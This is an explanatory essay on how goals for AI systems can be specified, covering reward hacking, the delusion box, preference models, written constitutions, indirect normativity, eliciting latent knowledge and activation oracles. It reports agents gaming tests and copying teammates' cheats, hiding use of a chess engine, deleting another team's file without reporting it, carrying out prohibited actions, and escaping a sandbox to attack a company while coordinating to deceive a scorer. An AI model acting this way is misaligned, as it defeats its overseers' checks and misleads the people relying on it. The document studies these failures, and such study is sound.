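Better estimates of a model's behaviour are useful only if people can say what the behaviour should be. ARC would accept any mathematically well-defined function that scores the model's outputs or states of the world, even one too slow to run in practice. If nobody can read the model's internal variables, people can't define the function in terms of them. They can instead compute a reward from tests or sensors, collect human judgements, write principles in ordinary language, or define the goal as the result of an idealised process of human judgement.

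### Tests and underspecification

Suppose two coding agents each have to write a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. The reward is the share of 20 visible tests that the program $p$ passes:

$$R(p) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbb{1}[p(x_i) = y_i].$$

The test years $x_i$ run from 1990 to 2009, and $y_i$ is the right answer for each. The first agent solves the task (`%` gives the remainder after division):

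```
year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The second agent memorises the answers:

```
year in {1992, 1996, 2000, 2004, 2008}
```

Both programs get the full reward of 1, but the second is wrong about 2028. A goal is *underspecified* if wanted and unwanted behaviour satisfy it equally well. This can happen without cheating. For example, an agent might mistakenly treat every fourth year as a leap year. Its program would also pass all 20 tests and would first go wrong in 2100.

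Hidden tests catch the memorised list more reliably than the honest mistake of treating every fourth year as a leap year. If an examiner also checks each program on 20 random years between 2001 and 2400, the list, which is wrong for almost a quarter of the years in that range, has about a 0.4% chance of passing. The every-fourth-year rule is wrong for three of the 400 years, so it passes 86% of the time.

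The tests also have to stay hidden from the model. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it was not meant to have.

Real agents exploit visible tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When told that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied a teammate's cheat when it was labeled "rejected".

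Tests are still attractive because software can run them millions of times without human labour, and people can agree on which agents passed. They work best when they cover everything people care about. A proof checker comes close because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so an agent can exploit little except a bug in the checker or a badly stated theorem.

### The delusion box

Even a test that covers every case is not enough if the agent can change the test's result. A car rewarded whenever its contact sensor detects no collision would get the full reward with the sensor unplugged.

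Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this problem with a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the environment and the agent. At each step $t$ the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program $d_t$ for the box. If the environment sends $o^e_t$, the agent observes

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything. Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of agent:

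| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of what it observes | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, preferably soon | Shows itself observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
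| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use, because the box hides the environment |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Honest work is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even if it would earn the full reward whenever there is no box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

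$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that expects half the maximum reward from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because success loses half its value with each step of delay. If it could fake success in three steps and really succeed in ten, a probability above $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%, that the box exists would be enough.

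Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can lose control of the box. In the simplified case they analyse, the reinforcement-learning agent's best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact.

These are idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau describe their results as arguments rather than theorems. A model trained with rewards need not be trying to maximise reward. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it unclear whether more of today's training would produce models that robustly do so. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the problem, but it seeks surprises, which few people want from a system such as a self-driving car. Another response is to define the goal over states of the world instead of observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*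 acknowledges that this requires the agent to have an accurate model of the world.

### How often current agents cheat

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark of how often agents reward hack on ordinary tasks, which covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, cheating in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

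Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be noise.

Gray Swan also counts behavior other than attempts to fool a scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The literal goal of freeing up space included nothing about the other team's work, so deleting the file satisfied it.

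Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents, trying to get a score on a cybersecurity test, escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. They were trying to control the measurement instead of doing the task, although they did not have a delusion box.

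### Examples and human preferences

People can often recognise what they want without being able to define it. They can label images that contain pedestrians, or pick the better of two answers from a chatbot. Labels and preferences can therefore express goals that nobody could write as a test, such as "explain this clearly to a child".

A common way to use preferences is to train a second network, a *reward model* $r$, to predict people's choices. For two answers $A$ and $B$, it assumes that

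$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If $A$ scores 2 points more than $B$, the formula predicts that people will choose $A$ about 88% of the time. Developers fit $r$ to many such comparisons and then train the main model to get high scores from $r$.

The resulting goal is underspecified in the same way as the 20 tests. If every labelled pedestrian is on a crossing, a network that detects crossings fits the labels perfectly. The reward model is also an opaque network, so nobody can tell what it rewards by reading it.

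Preferences are also limited because people can judge only what they notice. If a wrong answer looks as convincing as a right one, the two get the same score. One researcher at ARC therefore calls for "decoupled feedback", in which the AI does what the user will eventually judge to be good, without influencing the user to judge it favourably. The researcher treats this as a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to address, but ARC has not yet worked out how.

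An agent that learns its goal while it acts may try to influence what it learns. Suppose an office assistant gets a point for each report in the style its manager prefers, and it can write 100 short reports a day but only one long one. It would earn more points by persuading the manager to like short reports than by finding out what the manager needs. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when some kinds of agent have this incentive and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Indifference removes one reason to manipulate people, but the agent still has to learn the right goal from their answers.

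### Written principles

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec describe in English how a model should behave. They can mention honesty, privacy or harm without reducing them to numbers, and they can explain how to handle exceptions. The public can also read and criticise them, which is much harder with a reward model.

However, such a document has no formal semantics, meaning that no mathematical rule determines which behaviour complies with it. Someone or something has to interpret it, usually a language model. If $s$ is the document and $J$ is the interpreter, the specification for a model $f$ is effectively

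$$\forall x:\ J(s, x, f(x)) = \text{complies}.$$

Any mistake by $J$ becomes part of the specification, as with a recogniser network that defines "stop sign". If $f$ itself interprets the document, the check is also partly circular. For example, if $f$ interprets "be honest" as permitting white lies, it would pass the check even when it tells them.

The definition of one phrase in a stated goal can change what a model does. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" and left a strong chess program within its reach. Astra used the program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then defined the model's own ability as what it could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. With this definition, Astra did not use the program in any of five attempts, and lost.

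Five attempts is a small sample, but a model that still cheated half the time would have only a 3% chance of avoiding the program all five times. At least some apparent cheating therefore comes from an ambiguous instruction. However, the definition may also have made it obvious what Hoang was testing. Nobody can define every phrase in a constitution this carefully, either.

Clear rules are not always enough either. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside a task's permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in cybersecurity exercises but then carried them out, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Better definitions can fix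 a misunderstanding, but these models seem to have understood the rules.

AISI uses another language model to read each run and detect cheating. It checked this monitor against cases people had identified, and it treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss some cheating. A written rule can therefore support useful measurements, though not the kind of proof a verifier gives.

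### An idealised human judge

*Indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means describing a process that would arrive at the right goal instead of describing the goal itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which the value $U(w)$ of a possible world $w$ is how good a particular person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should then choose the action $a$ that maximises

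$$\mathbb{E}[U(w) \mid \text{do}(a)],$$

the value it expects if it does $a$. This can in principle express anything the person would care about, including things nobody has thought of yet. But "an idealised process of reflection" is not mathematics.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make it precise. The construction has roughly three steps:

1. Take data about a person's brain and define $H$ as a mathematical model that explains the data.
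2. Define a simulated environment with unlimited computing power, in which $H$ can think for as long as necessary and create other simulated people to help.
3. Let $U$ be the number that this process finally outputs. The AI's goal is to make $U$ as high as possible.

The AI's actions can affect $U$ because the simulated people can simulate the AI's world and grade what the AI did there. The definition refers only to data and programs, so it still makes sense even if the AI's internal variables are unreadable or change completely after retraining.

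Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI only needs reasonable beliefs about $U$, for example that torturing people would lower it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares $U$ to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but very hard to compute. Christiano thought the construction was the first precise goal that does not obviously lead to terrible results, though he does not regard it as an adequate solution.

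One difficulty is specifying the right person mathematically. In *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), Christiano warned about defining people by the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour. That program might describe the whole universe without isolating the person, or it might describe a simulation of the person run by a more powerful agent.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that even with a perfect model of a brain, someone has to decide whose brain to simulate, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Whether the simulated person can feel hungry might matter, since hunger makes people less charitable but may also be part of why they care about suffering. These seemingly technical choices could change the answer. Even if the answer is only slightly wrong, an AI that optimises it hard could end up far from what people want.

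The simulated person might not stay a good judge. In the online discussion of Christiano's post about the proposal, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, commenters suggested that the person might become resentful, go mad or give up the task for simulated pleasures. Christiano replied that the person would probably start by creating a pleasant environment and a community, but he accepted that someone who discovered they were hypothetical might change their moral views.

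Another commenter imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but does not reveal it. $U$ would still have exactly one value, but the AI could not work out from the definition that torture is bad. A goal can therefore be precise and still give an AI no practical guidance. Christiano hoped that an AI could learn about $U$ by observing people or asking them. That may well work, but the AI would again need to interpret human evidence correctly.

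The AI might also influence its own goal. If the simulated people try to predict what it will do, it could behave in a way that makes them choose an easy goal. One reply was that they should ignore the AI until they know how to deal with it safely. *An argument against indirect normativity* reports that Christiano took a further objection seriously. The discussion concerns blackmail, but the post deliberately does not explain the objection, so it is hard to judge how strong it is.

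*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* criticizes the whole approach for leaving the hard work to simulated people. It proposes instead to discover how humans make decisions, improve that procedure by its own standards and give the result to the AI. This would be easier to inspect, but it needs a theory of human decision-making that nobody has. Leaving questions to a good judge can be reasonable, but nobody can test the simulated people's judgment before relying on it.

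Later proposals try to avoid simulating a brain from scratch. *Question-answer counterfactual intervals*, or QACI, starts with a real occasion when a person receives a question in a computer file and later saves an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the file had contained a different question. Leake and Persson write this out as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. According to *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, it is easier to point to data connected with a human than to define something like "diamond" in terms of physics.

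The definition must still find the two files inside a mathematical model of the world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* proposes a function that separates a file from everything else, so that another file can replace it. The function is expected to return garbage in the vast majority of other worlds. The proposal therefore rests on the hope that the successful cases will outweigh the noise, which is a weak basis for a goal that an AI would pursue without limit.

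The ARC researcher who calls for decoupled feedback, speaking personally and not for ARC, favours a more modest version. The AI would keep its user safe, help the user learn about the world, and leave hard questions to the user's future self. Real people would then answer some of the questions that Christiano gave to simulated people. ARC has done little work on this approach, which still depends on decoupled feedback because an AI that manipulates its user can also manipulate the user's future self.

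### Could good behaviour be enough?

An imperfect goal might be good enough if models generalise well from it. Training on the 20 test years does not rule out the memorised list, but the agent may still learn the real rule. *Giving AIs safe motivations* makes an argument of this kind. Developers would first make sure an AI follows instructions on inputs where mistakes are safe. If they could also stop it from faking good behaviour, they could study how its behaviour carries over to dangerous inputs. They would not need a formal definition of human values.

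Gray Swan's results give this argument some support. Several models rarely cheat, although their developers cannot read most of what the models compute. Even Christiano, who leads ARC's search for an alternative, sees only a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down", he means that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He also thinks it fairly likely that the methods could work in principle but developers will not apply them well enough.

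He replies, as he did when defending ARC's plan, that rewarding behaviour cannot distinguish between models that behave identically in training. A coding agent might write the correct leap-year rule whenever it suspects that someone will check, and memorise answers otherwise. Punishing the cheating that developers catch might make the agent honest, or might only make it better at recognising checks. A model with ambitious long-term goals could behave even better in evaluations than an ordinary one, because doing so would help it get deployed.

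Some evidence suggests that bad habits generalise too. Vaid gave agents a new problem, with no record of other agents' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Faisal also reports research from Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

A low cheating rate in tests is good evidence of how a model will behave in similar situations, but weaker evidence of how it will behave when it has more to gain from cheating and less chance of being caught. *Giving AIs safe motivations* accepts that faked good behaviour would undermine its plan, and considers interpretability as one way to make models more transparent. Someone who hopes to rely on behavioural goals may still need to look inside the model to find out why it behaves well.

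## Stating a goal about things the model represents

A model that plans ahead needs a world model to predict what its actions will do. If that world model has a variable for diamonds or pedestrians, a goal can refer to the variable instead of to a test score or a camera image. But training doesn't label the variables, so someone has to find the right one, and find it again whenever the model changes how it represents the world.

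### Carrying a goal into a new world model

An agent has an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its world model and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. The term comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects. A goal about observations would keep its meaning, but the agent could then satisfy it by interfering with its own sensors, as with the delusion box.

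De Blanc's solution is to translate. Let $U$ give a value to every state in the old model $O_0$, and let $\phi$ turn each state of the new model $O_1$ into a state of the old one, or into several with probabilities. The new goal is then

$$U_1 = U \circ \phi.$$

To value a new state, the agent translates it into the old model and uses the value it finds there.

The translation should depend on how the two models behave, not on the names of their states. For each action $x$, let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be tables of what the agent observes in each state, and let $\psi$ translate from old to new. A good pair of translations satisfies

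$$T_1^x \approx \psi\, T_0^x\, \phi \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \approx A_0\, \phi,$$

and the same with the two models swapped. In other words, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts what happens there and translates the result back, it should get roughly the prediction that the new model gives directly. A program adjusts $\phi$ and $\psi$ to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

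De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see when it is at either end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The program found this translation:

| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
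| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

Only the new right end gets any value, which is surely what the designer wanted. But suppose the original goal had been to stand on old square 3, one step from the right end. New square 4 would then be worth 1 and the middle square about 0.5, although nobody decided that the middle square was half as good.

The example is also easy because the agent can see when it has succeeded. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. The method also needs a complete table of states for both models, which nobody has for a trained network.

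### Making diamonds

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of writing a program that, given unlimited computing power, would create as much diamond as physically possible. Diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to exactly four others, and a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. Nobody knows how to write the program, even though the goal is deliberately simple and avoids any argument about what people value.

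Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties. People may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. Even if they do, they may not know how to find diamonds in the agent's model.

AIXI, an idealised agent with enormous computing power, shows the second difficulty. It considers every program that could be producing its observations. We know what the programs' outputs mean, because they are predictions of what AIXI's camera will record, but we don't know what anything inside the programs means. The Arbital article *ontology identification* describes a hypothetical program that predicts well by simulating a universe, in which an advanced civilisation works out what the camera will show next. A goal about the number of real diamonds would then require finding that civilisation and decoding its thoughts, and this would work only if the civilisation had already counted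 the diamonds.

A designer could instead allow only models made of atoms, in which the number 6 marks each carbon atom and a list records its bonds. The agent can then count diamond easily until it discovers that atoms have parts. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) points out that the agent might find no carbon atoms in its new model and become indifferent between all the outcomes there. If it is 99.9999% sure of nuclear physics, it counts zero diamond in the worlds where nuclear physics is true, whatever it does. Its decisions then depend entirely on the remaining one-in-a-million chance that atoms are fundamental.

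If the agent cannot consider nuclear physics, it has to explain the evidence some other way. Its best theory might be that a gigantic computer made of fundamental atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's camera.

A sensible person would conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons. There is no general formula for drawing such conclusions, and drawing them can involve a choice about values, such as whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. Arbital's definition includes it, but only because the person who wrote it already knew about neutrons. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people cannot settle just by learning more about its brain.

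This can happen even if the agent discovers no new physics. A practical agent would represent a plane by its wings and engines rather than its atoms, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learned anything new about matter. It could ask its programmers what they meant, but it would first have to identify what corresponds to "programmers" in its new model.

### People value things they cannot observe

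People also have world models, and their goals refer to variables in those models. A *latent variable* is one that someone infers rather than observes, such as whether a smiling stranger is happy. John Wentworth's 2020 post *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values mostly depend on latent variables. People want others to be happy, not just look happy, and they can care about someone they will never meet or hear of.

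An AI that uses a person's world model to help them may therefore predict badly, but the AI's own model may have no variable that matches what the person cares about. For example, someone might value the happiness of ghosts, which probably has no counterpart in any accurate model. Trees are more likely to have one, because they form a pattern that recurs in many places, and studying one tree helps predict others, so even an alien with a very different world model could recognise the pattern. The *pointers problem* is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

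Asking people to choose does not solve this problem. If an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds, the person will rank worlds with mass graves in the news low, so the AI may learn that people prefer killings that go unreported. It could ask about its own actions instead, but people cannot foresee everything an action will lead to, and some actions may not fit their concepts. A premodern person would have had trouble judging a plan that involved genetic engineering.

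A good language model very likely represents what people mean by "happy" or "diamond" in ordinary cases. But a goal has to make the model act on that representation, and people can train the model only with answers they are able to give.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report the facts it represents when people cannot check the report. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. One network, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences may look good because they tamper with the camera. To predict the video in those cases, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow.

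Developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. This training could produce two very different reporters. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and translates them into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the video and actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

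| What happens | Camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, on which both reporters are always right and have the same loss. If a person mislabels a case, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it gives the same wrong answer as the person.

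More careful labelling helps only up to a point. Suppose a person operates the vault, secretly exploits one of 100 software flaws and then supplies the true label. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer will miss the exploit. One that imitates an observer who checks for all 100 flaws will catch it, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants might teach people that physics, but explaining it could take far more computation than training a network that uses it. People could also try to adopt the best available world model as their own. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond", so they would still face the problem of ontology identification.

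Christiano and colleagues also consider adding penalties to training that might favour the direct translator:

| Penalty on | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translating a few concepts seems simpler than simulating a person's whole way of thinking | The predictor's world model may be so large that translating it is more complicated |
| Computation | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may be easy enough on the training questions |
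| Using variables that the predictor computes late | The diamond's location comes before the final video | It may be clear early on that a person will be fooled |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits one predictor's particular variables | The simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense with any other |

The third failure is the least obvious. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. A person will then believe the diamond is safe whether or not it is stolen, and the predictor establishes this before computing whether the theft happens. A reporter that stops there to save computation answers "yes" even if the diamond is stolen.

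All these failures are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want something that works however capable models become. They don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. They also leave open whether a penalty on computation could work when combined with cleverly chosen data, or with checks that the reporter's answers are consistent across many situations.

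### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some variables must have a counterpart in another model. Take two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, about which both models make the same predictions. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Mediation:} \quad P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

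$$\text{Redundancy:} \quad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Mediation means that $\Lambda$ explains everything the two parts have in common. Redundancy means that either part alone determines $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of the gas. You can measure the temperature in either region, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

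The main theorem is that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. A mediating variable captures all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, and a redundant variable contains only information they share. So if a person's variable is natural, and therefore redundant, and the AI's latent variables mediate between $X_1$ and $X_2$, the person's variable is a function of the AI's.

No weaker condition on the person's variable gives this guarantee. The AI could use $X_1$ as its latent variable, which trivially meets the mediation condition. For the guarantee to hold, the person's variable would then have to be a function of $X_1$ alone. By the same argument, it would also have to be a function of $X_2$ alone, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

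The theorem also allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the batches. Whether most flips are heads is nearly redundant, since the two batches usually agree unless the coin is close to fair. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's majority, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

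For the braking rule, $X_1$ and $X_2$ could be the images from two cameras on a car. In clear daylight, either image is enough to tell whether a pedestrian is ahead, so the pedestrian's presence is a redundant variable. Any model whose latent variables explain everything the two images have in common must then contain that variable. In thick fog, the images may not show the pedestrian, and the guarantee weakens. The theorem gives no guarantee in the most important SmartVault case, where a thief fakes every camera's video, because no image then reveals that the diamond is gone.

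One could choose parts of the world other than camera images, but the theorem would still require both models to make the same predictions about them, and people want an AI partly because it predicts better than they do. The theorem also guarantees that some function exists without providing it or limiting how complicated it is. A flexible enough function can make almost any network appear to contain almost any algorithm.

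### Do different models learn the same variables?

Even without a guarantee, models might converge on similar variables in practice. Wentworth and Lorell think they largely do. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the things a word might refer to. Researchers find recognisable features in networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues on convergence between networks, and the success of merging different networks into one. Merging is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people often merge networks that started as copies of the same model.

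Other results are less encouraging. The GPT-2 and Pythia models seem to solve the John and Mary task in different ways. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer can also yield different features, though some of the difference comes from the autoencoders themselves.

Even if different networks converged on the same variables, that would not be enough for stating a goal. Two networks could share a variable that matches "pedestrian" on clear days but differs from what people mean by the word in unusual cases. Christiano and colleagues note that language models contain some structures people recognise and many they don't. Their greatest worry is messy mismatches that don't correspond to any human abstraction.

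### Building in the meanings

Designers could also choose a kind of world model whose variables already have meanings. Arbital's article suggests a language of objects, causes and categories in which a good model of the world would naturally have a category for diamond. A program could find that category by its structure, for example by looking for things bonded to four similar things. It could also look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. After each change to the model, the program would search again.

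In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related idea called "Scientist AI". It would build explicit theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions, instead of pursuing goals of its own.

In any such design, the terms may not keep the meanings the designer intended. A language that can describe the whole world can probably also describe a computer running some other program. The most accurate model might then be a simulation of that program, with the diamonds hidden inside it. Similarly, if training determines how a variable labelled "pedestrian" depends on the camera image, the variable may come to mean "looks like the pedestrians in the training data". Labels are more trustworthy for quantities that engineers can measure separately, such as the distances and speeds in ACAS Xu.

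### Asking a language model about activations

Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to answer questions about activations, which makes them a practical version of the reporter. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four models for this. To ask about an activation $v$ from the original model, they add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder in the question, scaled to the same length:

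$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The question after the placeholder might be "Is this statement true?" Each oracle was trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

They then tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a model follows hidden instructions in its prompt without mentioning them. The oracle scored 59% on this test, slightly better than the 52% for earlier methods.

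These tests avoid part of the labelling problem because the researchers planted the secrets and know the right answers. An oracle using only the visible text would be unlikely to name the word. But every secret was something people understand and know how to ask about. The oracle's training answers also come from people or from text, so its answer that a statement is true could still reflect what people believe.

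The oracles also miss a lot of information. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people. The models could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about these people, but the oracles for three open models recovered only about 14% of the facts from activations. The facts may not have been firmly encoded, since the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions. When an oracle is uncertain, it usually gives an answer without indicating the uncertainty.

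*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle trained further on activations from secret-keeping models can develop blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle may also favour whichever option comes last in a question, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options and averages the results. A new kind of model also needs a new oracle. For *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), researchers had to adapt the training code to a 27-billion-parameter model with a different design, and training took about 36 hours on one chip.

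*Natural language autoencoders* do without question-and-answer labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation $h$ in words and another to reconstruct $h$ from the description $z$ alone. Both learn to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

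where $R$ is the second model. Their autoencoders account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced Claude's answer.

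It is harder to check what a model believes, because nobody can observe its beliefs directly. The descriptions often suggest that Claude suspects a test when it has not said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how realistic the situations were, and the descriptions mentioned testing less often in the more realistic ones. The descriptions also contain many false claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, of the claims about the text Claude was reading, 64% were right about its theme but only 24% were right about specific details.

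That post also describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, which shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is true. Before the main training, an autoencoder learns from descriptions that Claude writes, and the experimenters told Claude to make them false. The resulting autoencoder accounted for 68% of the variation in activations, compared with 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were false. Even the normal one was right only 7.6% of the time after the main training, down from 21% before it. One likely explanation is that both autoencoders quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction. However, the experiment used a fifth as much data as Anthropic had for the same model, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is far more accurate.

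These readers are most useful for suggesting where to look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming them with other methods. An engineer could query an oracle about what a network represents in foggy scenes, then test the answer with a probe or by patching activations. Defining the goal as "the oracle outputs that the diamond is safe" would be much riskier, because a system searching for plans to meet that goal could succeed by exploiting the oracle's mistakes.

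## Using internal representations as the training objective

Once someone has found a direction in a model's activations that represents a concept, they can state goals that mention the concept, such as "detect pedestrians without relying on crossings", and train the model to meet them. But this training acts on the same activations used to check the model, so it may change what people can learn from the activations instead of what the model does.

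### Redirecting a model's search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes setting a model's goal directly. Suppose a model plans by searching for the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}[\,g(s) \mid a\,],$$

where $s$ is the future the model predicts and $g$ scores it. Someone with good enough tools would find the model's own concept of the intended goal, such as "what the user wants", and find the search. They would then replace $g$ with a score for that concept.

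This proposal assumes that the model has a suitable concept and that it plans with a general-purpose search whose target can be changed. People would still have to choose the right concept. Wentworth doubts that the proposal is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Developers would probably also have to reset the target repeatedly during training, before a half-formed search began optimizing for something else.

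Several objections in the comments on Wentworth's post concern the search. One commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that relies on specialised knowledge about winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, its tables of endgame results would be useless. Wentworth answers this kind of objection by arguing that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the destination is a useful guide wherever the destination is. A large model could easily use both kinds of shortcut, and would then pursue a new goal less competently than its old one. Another commenter pointed out that the proposal needs very good interpretability tools, while other safety methods can benefit from partial ones.

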